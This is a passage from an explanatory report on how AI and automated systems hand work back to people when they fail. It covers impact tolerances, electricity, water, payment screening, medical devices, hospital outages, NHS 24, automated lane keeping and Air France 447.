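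Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. An alert works best if the company has already decided how to respond. The invented company could stop taking bookings once 50 of its 70 assistants were busy, before a queue formed, leaving the other 20 to deal with trips still in progress.

If services stop early, some of the stops will prove unnecessary. Waymo's cars were operating adequately in the early afternoon. The electricity company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic, but a manager who believed them had a reason to wait. If power had returned at four, suspending the service at noon would have left people without rides unnecessarily.

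Smith objects to suspending driverless taxis as a long-term solution. He told ABC7 San Francisco that a janitor still has to get home in the middle of the night and an emergency room technician still has to reach the hospital. If a city comes to depend on driverless taxis, taking them off the road will itself disrupt travel, often when buses and trains are disrupted too.

A benefits office gains even less by pausing applications. If it closes its online form for a week, the people who would have applied still need the money, and most of them will apply on the morning the form reopens.

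## How can one tell where an interruption would do the most harm?

Once a queue has formed, staff can only choose which case to take next. An organisation can't afford reserve staff and regular drills for every task, so it can prepare better if it knows beforehand which interruptions would hurt people most. Five criteria help identify them: how soon harm begins, whether a safe state exists, whether anyone can undo the harm, how many people one failure affects, and whether trained people with working tools are still available.

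### The five criteria

The time until harm begins is the time between the AI system stopping and somebody being worse off, assuming nobody steps in. It is a few seconds for a car on a motorway, but it may be a weekend or a month for a benefit claim, depending on the claimant's savings. An organisation should base its estimate on the people who can wait least, not on the average.

A case can safely wait longer for staff to take over if it has a safe state and can still reach it after the AI system fails. A driverless car can stay parked for hours, but it needs working brakes, steering and software to park. A patient whose blood pressure depends on a drug has no safe state without that drug.

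Harm that someone can put right later is less serious than permanent harm. LMA's *Indicators of Harm* (2025), a scale from a trade association for insurers at Lloyd's of London, treats a short-term problem with no financial effect as inconvenience, but counts a financial loss as harm even if the firm can remedy it. Repaying money may not undo all the harm, however. A benefits office can backdate a late payment, but the claimant may already have lost her home.

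How many people one failure affects depends on what the cases share. Counting pumps as separate risks gives the wrong answer if they all depend on one model or network.

The last criterion is whether people who can do the task are on duty and have the tools for it. A caseworker needs the claimant's file and a way to pay the claimant, and instructions for working on paper are useless if the only copy is on the failed network. The score for this criterion can worsen over the years as experienced staff leave.

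### How the criteria combine

Suppose that one cause returns *n* cases to *k* trained and equipped staff. Each takeover lasts *T* minutes, and each case can wait *S* minutes, including any time in a safe state. If every member of staff takes one case after another, the number of cases that nobody reaches in time is

*n* − *k* × ⌊*S* ÷ *T*⌋

or zero if the result is negative. The half-brackets mean that *S* ÷ *T* is rounded down, because half a takeover helps nobody.

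On the imaginary ward with thirty patients, six nurses, ten-minute takeovers and a half-hour safe state, the formula gives twelve patients whose care no nurse takes over in time. Extending the safe state to fifty minutes or adding four nurses would reduce that number to zero. If the nurses have no syringes or ordinary pumps, *k* is zero and they cannot take over the care of any of the thirty patients, however many nurses are present. The formula assumes that a nurse can leave each patient after ten minutes and that all patients can wait equally long, so a real ward would probably do worse.

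The formula leaves out whether the harm is permanent, which determines how much the twelve cases matter. It is far worse for twelve patients to go without insulin than for twelve appointment letters to arrive late. Adding up scores can mislead for the same reason. A task whose interruption would kill a few people within minutes might get the same total as one whose interruption would mildly annoy a whole city.

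Ranking by sector is even worse, because tasks within a sector differ so much. Most lists would put health care near the top, but a hospital can go a day without appointment reminders more easily than a benefits claimant can go a day without food.

The harm from an interruption varies just as widely in the electricity sector. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries, covers the equipment and software that run physical processes such as pumps and turbines. It gives a hypothetical example of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Engineers would lose little if that system stopped for an afternoon, but the work of matching electricity supply to demand, perhaps at the same company, cannot stop for even a minute.

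### Impact tolerance

UK financial regulators require firms to set an impact tolerance. *Operational resilience* (2026), from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), defines this as the maximum tolerable disruption to an important service, measured in time and any other relevant way. For the FCA, the limit is the point at which further disruption could cause "intolerable harm" to one or more clients, or endanger the financial system or its markets.

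The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, is concerned with risks to the firm itself, to insurance policyholders and to financial stability. One service can therefore have two tolerances. In a PRA example, a firm that holds securities for small investment companies judges that a disruption could harm its customers after six hours and threaten the firm after eight, so it plans for six hours to meet both tolerances.

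To find the limit, a firm can imagine the service being unavailable for a certain time, judge the damage, and then repeat the exercise with a longer stoppage. The PRA tells firms to ignore the cause and probability of the disruption and to make sure the limit holds at peak times. It also wants them to choose particular services rather than whole business lines such as mortgages, which avoids the problem with ranking by sector.

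The tolerance applies to each disruption separately. That could be a weakness with AI suppliers, whose outages are frequent and mostly short. A service could stop for an hour on each of ten days without exceeding a two-hour limit, so an organisation should probably also track total downtime.

A service can also exceed its tolerance while it is still running. The PRA does not count a service as within tolerance if its data are unreliable, and it accepts that continuing may do more harm than stopping. This matters for AI systems, which can keep running after their answers have become wrong. But firms may also breach their tolerances by taking systems offline to contain an attack, as the law firm A&O Shearman points out in *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026). The PRA says a tolerance should not force a firm into inappropriate action, such as restarting a service too early.

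In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice with AI. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), it proposed no new rules and expects firms to apply the existing ones. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that firms should stress-test their AI systems, keep fallback options and know whether they rely on a single model. Some of that reliance may be indirect, so Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to find out which of their suppliers depend on AI.

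### Setting a tolerance for a claims office

A benefits office can use this method. The service is a decision on a claim, whether software or a person makes it. In the hypothetical claims office, staff close only 200 of each day's 1,000 claims when the AI system stops. Suppose most claimants can wait fifteen working days for a decision.

Fifteen days would be too long for the AI system to stop, because 12,000 claims would pile up and staff who can clear 100 old claims a day would need 24 weeks to clear them. To keep the wait within fifteen working days, the backlog must stay below about 1,500 claims. It reaches that size in less than two days, or in little more than one in January if 1,500 claims arrive each day and staff still close only 200. The office might therefore set its tolerance at one working day or 1,500 unfinished claims, whichever comes first.

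One day may still be too long for a claimant who has run out of money. Since the FCA's definition refers to harm to even one client, an office that followed it strictly would have to plan for that claimant. Deciding every claim within hours would be very expensive. The office could instead treat emergency payments as a separate service, with a same-day limit and a few caseworkers who can make the payments by hand.

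### Electricity

CISA gives examples of AI at each level of industrial control, but it mixes established uses with potential ones and does not name any power company that has adopted them. In most of the examples, AI has an advisory role, such as looking for early signs of faulty equipment, predicting when equipment will need maintenance and making recommendations to operators. Suppliers are also adding models that predict changes in grid frequency, which falls when demand exceeds supply. Some modern controllers, which sit closer to the machinery, run small models for tasks such as load balancing.

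If an advisory model stops, operators have less information but service continues. An AI system that controls equipment directly is more dangerous because problems can grow before operators notice. CISA therefore recommends limiting such control unless a person is involved, and says that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these settings.

Older automatic equipment protects the grid without AI. Generators have governors that raise their output when the frequency falls. Relays cut off a faulty line in a fraction of a second, and if the frequency falls too far, other relays disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid. This leaves the grid in a safe state but endangers any disconnected customer who relies on a ventilator at home.

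CISA wants every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control. The fastest tasks can revert only to traditional automation, because nobody can correct the grid's frequency by hand from one second to the next. People can take over slower decisions, such as which power stations to run in the next few hours, as long as they still have measurements and working telephones. CISA gives no figure for how long they could continue, but it warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, much as Bainbridge expected.

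### Water

CISA's advice also covers water, but its examples do not describe AI at any particular waterworks, so they are weak evidence that AI already decides how much chlorine to add to a town's supply.

Much of the protection at a waterworks is simple. A float switch can stop a pump when a tank is full, and an alarm can shut off the supply if the chlorine level is wrong. Stored water then gives staff time to respond. If a town uses 10 million litres a day and its tanks hold 5 million litres of treated water, full tanks last twelve hours on an average day. In a heatwave that raises demand by half, they last eight hours if full and four if half empty.

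When staff doubt the treatment, stopping the waterworks and using stored water is usually safer than keeping the waterworks running. Dry taps are serious, but most of the harm ends when the water returns. If untreated water has reached the taps, people may already have drunk it.

How long people can run the works by hand depends on how many sites they have to visit. Suppose twelve pumping stations each need a half-hour visit every four hours, including travel. The visits take six hours of work in every four-hour period, so two people must be on duty at all times, which takes six people a day in eight-hour shifts. With only six trained people, the company could manage for several days before exhaustion became a danger, but it would need a larger team to continue for a month.

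They would also need a way to check the water. CISA suggests training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, including their own senses and readings of vibration, temperature or voltage. An experienced operator may hear that a pump is failing, but detecting bacteria requires a laboratory test, so the company also needs a laboratory that works without the failed system.

### Payments

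Banks' use of AI is better documented. *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly?*, an opinion article by Sandra Galletti and Steve Goldman of MIT, lists fraud detection, credit decisions and checks for money laundering as uses. HSBC uses AI to analyse hundreds of millions of transactions a month. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80 per cent of the 105 firms that completed a Bank of England and FCA survey in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out.

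These uses mostly involve payment checks and related decisions, so money could often still move if the AI stopped. In April 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risks could increase rapidly. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee has asked for more work on AI agents in payments.

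A bank whose fraud model fails can fall back on fixed rules, such as releasing small payments to familiar recipients and holding large ones to new recipients. Holding a payment protects the bank's customer from fraud, but it may leave someone else without wages. Galletti and Goldman warn that banks have cut back their older manual and rule-based routes, so the fallback in the written plan may no longer be able to cope.

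Staff could not replace a model that screens a bank's payments, even for a day. Suppose the bank handles a million payments a day and the model flags 1,000 for staff, who need a minute to check each one. Two people can check those in an ordinary shift. If the model stopped and staff had to check every payment, the bank would need about 2,100 people.

The committee has also set an impact tolerance for the financial system. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024), the system should be able to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due, even in severe but plausible disruptions. This deadline makes the time of a failure important, because staff may have most of the day to clear the held payments if the failure happens at nine in the morning, but very little time if it happens at four in the afternoon.

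### Ten tasks compared

The scores below are the author's judgements, not measurements. They run from 1 (least worrying) to 3 (most worrying) and assume that an AI system does the task, whether or not one does today.

| Task | Time until harm | Safe state | Undoing the harm | Reach of one failure | People and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infusion pump giving a blood-pressure drug | 3: minutes | 3: none without the drug | 3: death or organ damage | 2: one patient, or all on the same software | 1: nurses and ordinary pumps nearby |
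| Hospital appointment booking | 1: days | 1: existing bookings stand | 2: some delays worsen illness | 2: one hospital's patients | 1: telephones and printed lists |
| Emergency call handling | 3: minutes | 3: callers cannot wait | 3: deaths | 3: a city or region | 2: trained staff, perhaps too few |
| Driving at speed, nobody at the wheel | 3: seconds | 2: the roadside, if the car can reach it | 3: deaths | 2: one car, or a whole fleet | 3: nobody can take over in time |
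| Bus timetable enquiries | 1: hours | 1: printed timetables | 1: a missed bus | 2: many passengers | 1: staff and signs |
| Grid balancing | 3: seconds | 2: disconnection saves the grid, not every customer | 2: power returns, but some harm lasts | 3: possibly millions | 2: older automation, but people are too slow |
| Predicting generator faults | 1: weeks | 1: routine servicing | 1: mostly extra cost | 1: one site | 1: engineers and gauges |
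| Disinfecting drinking water | 2: hours | 2: stored water, for hours | 3: serious illness | 3: a town | 2: few staff, many sites |
| Screening payments for fraud | 2: hours | 2: fixed rules, for some payments | 2: banks recover only some losses | 3: all of a bank's customers | 3: far too many payments |
| Benefit claim, claimant without savings | 2: days | 2: an emergency payment, if available | 2: backdated money cannot undo an eviction | 3: thousands | 2: fewer staff know how each year |

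Emergency call handling looks worst overall because callers can't wait long, an interruption affects many people, and there is no safe state. The infusion pump scores as badly on the first three criteria, but when only one patient is affected, a nurse can rescue them with an ordinary pump. She couldn't do this for thirty patients at once, so in a mass handback the infusion pump should score 3 for people and tools.

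Some scores depend on local arrangements. A driver at the wheel would improve the score for driving, though perhaps not by much if the driver were distracted. The benefit claim would score better if the office had tested its emergency payments, and worse if only the AI system could issue them.

The table also treats each task separately, whereas the PRA asks firms to consider related services that might fail together. Software that plans nurses' shifts would score low on its own, because a missing rota harms nobody for hours. But if the handback alert uses that rota to choose whom to contact, and both systems fail, a patient's alert could have nobody to answer it. Far more tasks depend on electricity, as the San Francisco blackout showed.

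## How does handback work in health care?

Devices, queues and conversations need different handback arrangements. If the software that adjusts a ventilator fails, a nurse may have a few minutes to help one patient. If the software that sorts a hospital's X-rays fails, a radiologist may have hours, but must first find out which images the software had already processed. A person who has told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts can close the app before anyone replies.

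### Devices that control the body

A closed-loop device measures something in a patient's body and adjusts the treatment to match, without waiting for a person. Automated insulin pumps are one example. An anaesthesia machine can adjust the drug to the patient's brain activity, and a ventilator can give more oxygen when the patient's blood oxygen falls.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such devices before manufacturers can sell them. Its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives advice that manufacturers don't have to follow if they can meet the law in another way. Most of the advice applies to control software of any kind. The FDA asks manufacturers who use machine learning to discuss that part of the design with its staff.

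The FDA takes its definition of a fallback mode from IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for closed-loop devices. A device enters this mode when it detects a fault and stops operating as usual. In one of the FDA's examples, a sensor comes loose from a device that delivers a drug. The device alerts staff and keeps giving the drug at a preset rate. It also shows them how much of the drug the patient has received, the patient's vital sign history, why the mode changed and how to solve the problem.

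As with the insulin drip, neither the current setting nor an earlier one is always safer. Suppose a premature baby needs 30 per cent oxygen in the evening, and overnight the device raises this to 55 per cent because her lungs are getting worse. Then the sensor falls off her foot. If the device returns to 30 per cent, she may soon have too little oxygen. If it stays at 55 per cent, she is probably safe for the moment, but too much oxygen can damage a premature baby's eyes, so a nurse still has to come soon.

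The nurse may also find a sicker baby than she expects. The monitor may have been silent all night because the device kept the baby's oxygen level normal. The FDA warns that a device can hide a patient's decline in this way. Without the device, staff would have noticed an alarm or the need to keep turning up the treatment. The FDA therefore recommends that devices display the current and past amounts of treatment, and that they warn staff when delivery has been at its maximum for longer than expected and the patient is still outside the target range.

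Any alert meant to control a risk counts as an alarm under a related standard, IEC 60601-1-8. A manufacturer following the FDA's advice would test a handback message as strictly as any other alarm.

### How long staff have

The FDA asks manufacturers to consider how quickly users can react, whether they can reach the device's controls and what training they need. It also asks manufacturers to check that users can do what the fallback mode requires. The time available varies with the treatment and who is nearby.

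During an operation, an anaesthetist is normally in the room and can respond within seconds. A fixed dose of anaesthetic doesn't stay suitable for long, because what is enough during a quiet stretch may be too little when the surgeon next cuts. In intensive care, a nurse may be a few metres from a patient on a ventilator. The ventilator must keep pushing air into the lungs whatever happens to the software that sets the oxygen, because a patient who can't breathe comes to harm within minutes.

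A person who uses an insulin pump at home is both the patient and the one who takes over. A preset insulin rate may keep him safe for hours if his glucose is steady. But low glucose can make people confused or unconscious, so he may be unable to take over when he most needs to. The alarm should also reach someone else, such as a partner with a phone by the bed.

For some treatments, handing control to a person is a poor fallback, even if that person is close by. According to the FDA, one benefit of closed-loop devices is that they can deliver treatment when there is too little time for manual control. If such a device fails, the patient needs another automatic controller or a different treatment.

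Even when a nurse can take over, she can't copy what the device did. In an FDA example, staff in a clinical study changed an infusion once an hour, while a device following the same rules might change it much more often. The nurse will probably return to roughly hourly changes, so the patient's readings may swing more widely, and the doctor may have to accept a wider target range until the device resumes.

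Handing control back to staff is harder when two devices are treating the same patient. One might control blood pressure and the other the depth of anaesthesia. The FDA asks manufacturers to study how such devices affect each other. If the blood-pressure device fails and holds its dose while the other deepens the anaesthetic, the patient's blood pressure may fall, because anaesthetics lower it and the held dose was right only for the lighter anaesthetic. It may be safer for the anaesthetist to take over from both devices.

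The FDA recommends that, before automatic control resumes, the device prompt staff to enter any treatment they gave by hand. Limits on the total dose should count any drug already given that has not yet taken effect.

All of this is design advice and doesn't show how often handbacks succeed. The FDA recommends that clinical studies record how users respond when faults occur, because some mistakes appear only when people use a device in realistic conditions.

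### Queues of scans, patients and prescriptions

A hospital might use software that reads chest X-rays and moves any with a suspected collapsed lung to the top of the radiologist's list. If the software failed at 11 a.m., it might have finished 180 of the 240 chest X-rays taken since midnight, started 15 and not opened the other 45. An X-ray the software never opened may look the same on the radiologist's screen as one in which it found nothing, because neither has a warning beside it.

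Staff can find the missing cases by comparing two lists. The hospital's image archive holds every X-ray, whether or not the AI is working, and the software's log holds every finished result. A person needs to read any X-ray in the archive that has no finished result in the log. That gives 60 cases, including the 15 that the software had started. If each new image carried a "not yet assessed" label until its result arrived, staff could see the missing cases without searching for them.

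The 180 finished results may need attention too. If the software lost power, the results are probably as accurate as usual. But if its accuracy had been falling since six in the morning, staff have to reopen everything it finished after that time.

The radiologist needs about four minutes to read each of the 60 X-rays, or four hours for them all. If she takes them in order of arrival, an urgent case waits about two hours on average. She could instead spend half a minute glancing at each image before reading any properly. She would then find the urgent cases after 15 minutes on average, and everyone else would wait half an hour longer. A glance can miss a small collapse, so she should also look at the reason for each X-ray and bring forward patients from the emergency department.

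Unlike an X-ray, a patient in the emergency department can change while waiting. If the software that sorts patients by urgency (triage) fails, staff should quickly see any patients it hasn't ranked, because nobody knows how ill they are. The other patients' ranks go out of date within hours, faster than those of benefit claims. A patient with chest pain whom the software ranked as low risk three hours ago may now need a nurse before a new arrival with a sprained wrist.

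With repeat prescriptions, the deadline is the day the patient's tablets run out. Suppose an AI system that checks requests for a group of surgeries stops working with 300 requests in the queue, 20 of them from patients with less than two days' supply. Staff have to rank the requests by both run-out date and drug, because missing a few cholesterol tablets does little harm, but suddenly stopping an epilepsy medicine can cause seizures.

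When an AI system hands a case back to staff, the record should list each step separately. Otherwise a pharmacist may assume "checked" means the system has checked both the dose and clashes with other medicines, when it has confirmed only the dose.

Where the rules allow it, a pharmacist can issue a few days' supply as a safe interim measure while the request waits. Approving all 300 requests in full would be quicker but riskier, because the system may have held some back for a good reason, such as an overdue blood test.

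### Conversations with patients

People enter their symptoms into a symptom checker, which suggests what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. A person may use a mental-health chatbot for weeks. Users of either may need a clinician or a crisis line (a phone or text service for people who may harm themselves).

A chatbot that displays a crisis line's number has not handed the case back, because nobody has accepted it. The person in danger still has to call, perhaps wait, and explain the situation again. Displaying the number is still useful and may be the most a general-purpose chatbot can do, but the number will be wrong if the chatbot has misidentified the person's country.

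A service with its own staff can also ask whether the user would like to talk to a person, connect them, and keep the conversation open until that person has replied. If the user agrees, it can pass on a short summary of what has happened and whether he is alone, so that he doesn't have to repeat everything. Somebody also has to decide what to do if the user stops answering, and the service may not know his name or address. Sending an ambulance without his agreement could save his life, but if people expect this, some will hide their suicidal thoughts from the chatbot.

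False alarms limit how readily a service can transfer people to staff. Suppose 100,000 people talk to a chatbot each day and 100 of them are in immediate danger. The software recognises 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, which is 999 people. The service makes 1,089 transfers a day, and only about one in twelve concerns somebody in immediate danger. If each transfer takes 20 minutes, staff spend 363 hours a day on them, or nearly 50 full shifts.

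The chatbot could first ask each flagged person directly about thoughts of suicide. If this removed nine in ten of the false alarms, about 100 would remain, and the work would fall to roughly 60 hours a day. But some of the 90 people in danger may deny it. If five do, the chatbot would not transfer them, although some of them might have told a person the truth. The extra transfers also have some value, since many of those people may be unhappy and glad to talk to someone.

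A fair test of such a service has to check whether users actually reach a person. Testers can play people in distress from a written script and record how many get through and how long it takes. If they record only whether the chatbot showed the right phone number, it could get a perfect score even if nobody answered the calls. They should also arrange the test with the crisis line beforehand, so that counsellors don't keep real callers waiting while they talk to testers.

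The chatbot may also stop working partway through one of these conversations, and an error page may then be the only reply to a user who was describing a plan to die. The page can still show crisis numbers if it is stored on separate equipment.

### Hospital outages in Singapore and New Zealand

Hospitals have much more experience with outages of ordinary computer systems than with outages of AI. The 2026 outages in Singapore and New Zealand, for example, were IT failures rather than AI failures.

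On 13 October, Singapore's public hospitals and clinics lost several services for nine and a half hours because of a fault in the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to find one another. According to The Straits Times' *Missed security update led to 9 1⁄2 hours public healthcare service outage*, a contractor had not carried out a security update that the system needed before a scheduled worldwide change. The failure affected appointment bookings, visitor registration, the dispensing of medicines and billing in all three public health care groups.

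Staff rescheduled about 4,000 outpatient appointments, and some patients waited up to two hours longer. Journalists visited seven institutions for CNA's *Business as usual for most patients as public healthcare clusters recover* (2026), and most patients there described few or no problems that day. Three weeks later, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state for health, told Parliament that there were no reported incidents affecting patient safety.

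The hospitals brought in extra staff, who worked by hand. Clinicians could still read some patient records but could not add to them. A read-only copy lets a doctor look up an allergy, but it starts going out of date immediately, so a nurse who gives a drug at noon has to write it down somewhere the evening shift will look.

The health system had two data centres, but both used the same DNS service, so switching between them would not have helped. A member of parliament asked whether it was risky for one agency, Synapxe, to run the technology for all three groups. Tan replied that splitting it up would not necessarily have prevented the failure and could have made it much harder to diagnose and repair, The Straits Times reports. That may be true of this fault, but separate systems would still make it less likely that a patient turned away by one hospital would face the same problem at the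 next.

It is encouraging that no harm was reported, but a count of what happened to patients would be stronger evidence. If one of the 4,000 postponed appointments would have revealed a cancer, nobody would know within three weeks. Staff busy with paper forms may also report fewer incidents than usual.

A second outage reached Singapore a month later, when a fault in Microsoft's e-mail and scheduling service began on 13 November and lasted more than 24 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Most Microsoft services in S’pore restored after outage* (2026). SingHealth, one of the three health care groups, was among the organisations that later announced that their e-mail was working again. Microsoft blamed a network upgrade and said the problem had nothing to do with AI agents. CNA's *'Microsoft-sponsored holiday'* (2026) describes workers in Singapore who switched to other channels or put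 tasks on hold. A hospital can manage without e-mail more easily than without its pharmacy system, unless it relies on e-mail to send emergency instructions.

In New Zealand, hospitals in Auckland and Northland lost some clinical and operational systems overnight in January 2026. The Otago Daily Times article *Massive IT outage at North Island hospitals blamed on govt cuts* quotes a memo with instructions for staff to use whiteboards and paper tracking forms, and to be "super careful" if hand-writing blood tube labels. Laboratories would telephone results to the wards and then send them on paper through pneumatic tubes.

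The warning about labels was sensible. A computer copies the patient's name correctly every time it prints a label, but a tired nurse writing forty labels by hand can get a name wrong. The result can then go to the wrong patient, and a doctor may treat somebody for an illness they don't have.

The public service union blamed the outage on staff cuts and described "complete chaos". Health New Zealand, which runs the hospitals, said that the outage lasted around 12 hours and that patient care continued safely. Each had a reason to describe the night as it did, but both accounts could be partly true, since staff can keep patients safe through a chaotic night by working much harder. A count of mislabelled samples and late results would help settle the disagreement, and the hospitals were holding a review when the Otago Daily Times reported on the outage.

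All three outages lasted about a day or less. A ransomware attack, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment, can leave a hospital without its records for weeks. Staff can reschedule a day's appointments, but they can't do this every day for a month.

### Whether paper is enough

Singapore's experience in October somewhat supports the view that paper procedures are an adequate fallback. But Ng, in *Two tech outages in a month are a warning for Singapore’s hospitals*, argues that hospitals will need backup systems that go beyond manual fallbacks as they rely more deeply on clinical AI.

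The outages are a weak test of this disagreement because doctors and nurses lost records, messages and labels but still knew how to diagnose and treat their patients. Paper can replace a record or a message fairly well. If an AI system had been choosing the treatment, a blank form would not have helped the nurse work out the dose.

Printed charts can guide some clinical decisions. A nurse can use one to look up how much insulin to give for each range of blood glucose, and another to add up a score from a patient's pulse, breathing and temperature that shows whether he is getting worse. These charts are cruder than software that uses hundreds of readings, but one that everyone understands may be good enough for one night.

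Singapore's hospitals also postponed work, so their manual procedures had to handle a smaller load than on a normal day. An outpatient clinic can postpone appointments, but an emergency department can't put off its patients. If a hospital has used AI to read twice as many scans with the same staff, it won't have enough radiologists when the AI stops, even if its paper procedures work.

The best argument for paper is that clinicians did all of this work before AI, and many still can. That argument is convincing in the first years of a system's use, but it weakens as experienced staff leave. Some may lose skill before they leave, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested but did not prove. The FDA includes skill degradation among the hazards that makers of closed-loop devices should consider. Ng's case therefore grows stronger the longer a hospital has used its AI.

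A second AI model can fail along with the first, as one hosted in Singapore's second data centre might have done on 13 October. Simple software that runs on a ward laptop without a network could be more useful than a better model that nobody can reach. Paper is probably enough where staff still regularly make the decisions the AI makes and can postpone some of the work, but the hospital needs more than paper where they rely on the AI for judgement or speed.

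### NHS 24

Call handlers at NHS 24, Scotland's telephone service for urgent care, have recently become more reliant on software. They answer around two million calls a year on the national 111 line, assessing symptoms, looking for signs of danger and directing people to the right care, such as an out-of-hours doctor or an emergency department. According to ITPro, NHS 24 has introduced an AI-powered "clinical reasoning engine" to support them in this work.

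A call handler is already on the line, so if the engine fails, the caller doesn't have to wait for someone. But the handler may have relied on the engine for part of the clinical judgement. She can hear that the caller is breathless but may not know which question to ask next. A fallback would need a set of questions that works without the engine, and enough nurses or doctors to advise on the calls those questions don't settle.

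It would also need staff time. Two million calls a year average about 5,500 a day, with more when doctors' surgeries are closed. If a call took 10 minutes with the engine and 15 without it, a full day's outage would add more than 450 hours of work, or about 60 shifts. Call handlers without the engine might also be more cautious. If they sent an extra 5 per cent of callers to emergency departments, Scotland's hospitals would receive about 275 more patients that day.

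NHS 24 replaced its whole platform at once, within a fixed period. Ann-Marie Gallacher, its chief information officer, told ITPro that this was necessary because the reasoning engine was the most powerful tool the service had. Replacing everything at once spares staff a period of working with two systems, but it may also leave them without the old software to fall back on. For a few years, many call handlers will still remember how they worked with it.

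Gallacher also described global outages during the project, including one at the network company Cloudflare, that "stopped us in our tracks". NHS 24 was still installing technology for its new platform at the time. After the launch, the same kind of failure could affect callers as well as engineers, and a call handler would need to know within seconds whether to wait for the screen to recover or switch to the printed questions.

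## How does handback work in transport?

Handback in transport depends on whether the vehicle can stop safely and whether anybody aboard can take over. A car can usually stop within seconds, while an aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. A metro train that stops in a tunnel is unlikely to hit anything, but its passengers still need a way out.

### Cars with a driver

An automated lane keeping system steers, accelerates and brakes on motorway-type roads. While it is on, it drives the vehicle in place of the driver, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets international rules for these systems. It came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The regulation first limited the systems to 60 km/h and now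 allows up to 130 km/h.

The car must continuously check that the driver is available, well before the driver has to take over. It must detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it can't, it gives a warning, and if nothing changes within 15 seconds, it prompts the driver to take over. In the insulin example, the software had no such check and sent its first alert to a nurse who was busy with another patient.

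A "transition demand" is the regulation's term for the car's request that the driver take over. If an event is known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. The car makes the demand immediately when it detects a system fault or something that could not have been foreseen, such as roadworks or bad weather.

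The car keeps driving while it asks the driver to take over. It shows a visual signal with a sound or a vibration, and it switches off any film or game on its built-in screens. Within four seconds the warning must become stronger and include something the driver can feel. The car may slow down during this time but normally may not stop. The driver can accept by taking hold of the wheel, provided the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Together, these checks are a better test of whether the driver is ready than pressing a button.

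If the driver does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", no sooner than ten seconds after the demand to take over unless the failure is severe. It turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, it covers about 360 metres in the ten seconds and another 160 while braking. The driver can still take over during the braking, and so has about 19 seconds from the demand until the car stops, but the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator took nearly 26 seconds to take over.

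Ten seconds is too long to wait when a danger appears suddenly. If a lorry drops its load 100 metres ahead, a car at 130 km/h reaches it in less than three seconds. The regulation makes the car responsible for emergency braking, even if it has already signalled the driver to take over.

Where the car stops also matters. A system that works above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre so it can reach a hard shoulder. A slower system may stop in its own lane, which is reasonable in a traffic jam. But even a car that can change lanes may still stop in fast traffic if the next lane is full or a sensor has failed. After it stops, the car cannot move again until somebody drives it, and the system stays off until the driver restarts the engine.

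### Air France 447

An aircraft, unlike a car, cannot pull over and stop. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The French air accident investigators, the BEA, published their final report in 2012. The autopilot was conventional automation, not AI, but the accident shows in unusual detail how a handback to trained staff can fail.

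The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in charge. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The readings no longer agreed, and at 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic engine control. The flight computers also switched to a simpler mode that no longer kept the pilots from stalling the aircraft, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift.

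The aircraft was still flying normally at that moment. If the pilots had kept the nose angle and engine power close to their usual settings, they could probably have waited for the ice to clear. The ice affected the speed readings for about a minute at most.

The situation looked more confusing to the pilots. An alarm signalled that the autopilot had disconnected, the speed on the left-hand display fell sharply, and several fault messages appeared, but none clearly indicated that the airspeed readings disagreed. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat took the controls and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled within about a minute of the disconnection.

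A stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The warning later stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected the data. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The co-pilots also had trouble sharing control. The pilot on the left once took over, and his colleague took control back almost immediately without saying so.

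The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already falling fast. The investigators thought that only a crew that understood the situation well could perhaps have recovered from the stall. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, but a simple response would have been enough only during about the first minute.

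Under Regulation 157, a car normally keeps driving for at least ten seconds after it signals the driver to take over. The Airbus autopilot disconnected at the same moment the alarm sounded. It could hardly have kept adjusting to unreliable speed readings, but a fallback that held the nose and power steady might have given the pilots time to think. This is easier to see in hindsight, and the same fallback could be dangerous if the aircraft were already climbing steeply when the readings failed.

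### Practice in flying by hand

According to the BEA, neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude or dealing with unreliable airspeed there. Pilots at the time mostly trained for stalls at low altitude, where they learned to lose as little height as possible. At high altitude, they have to lower the nose and accept losing height.

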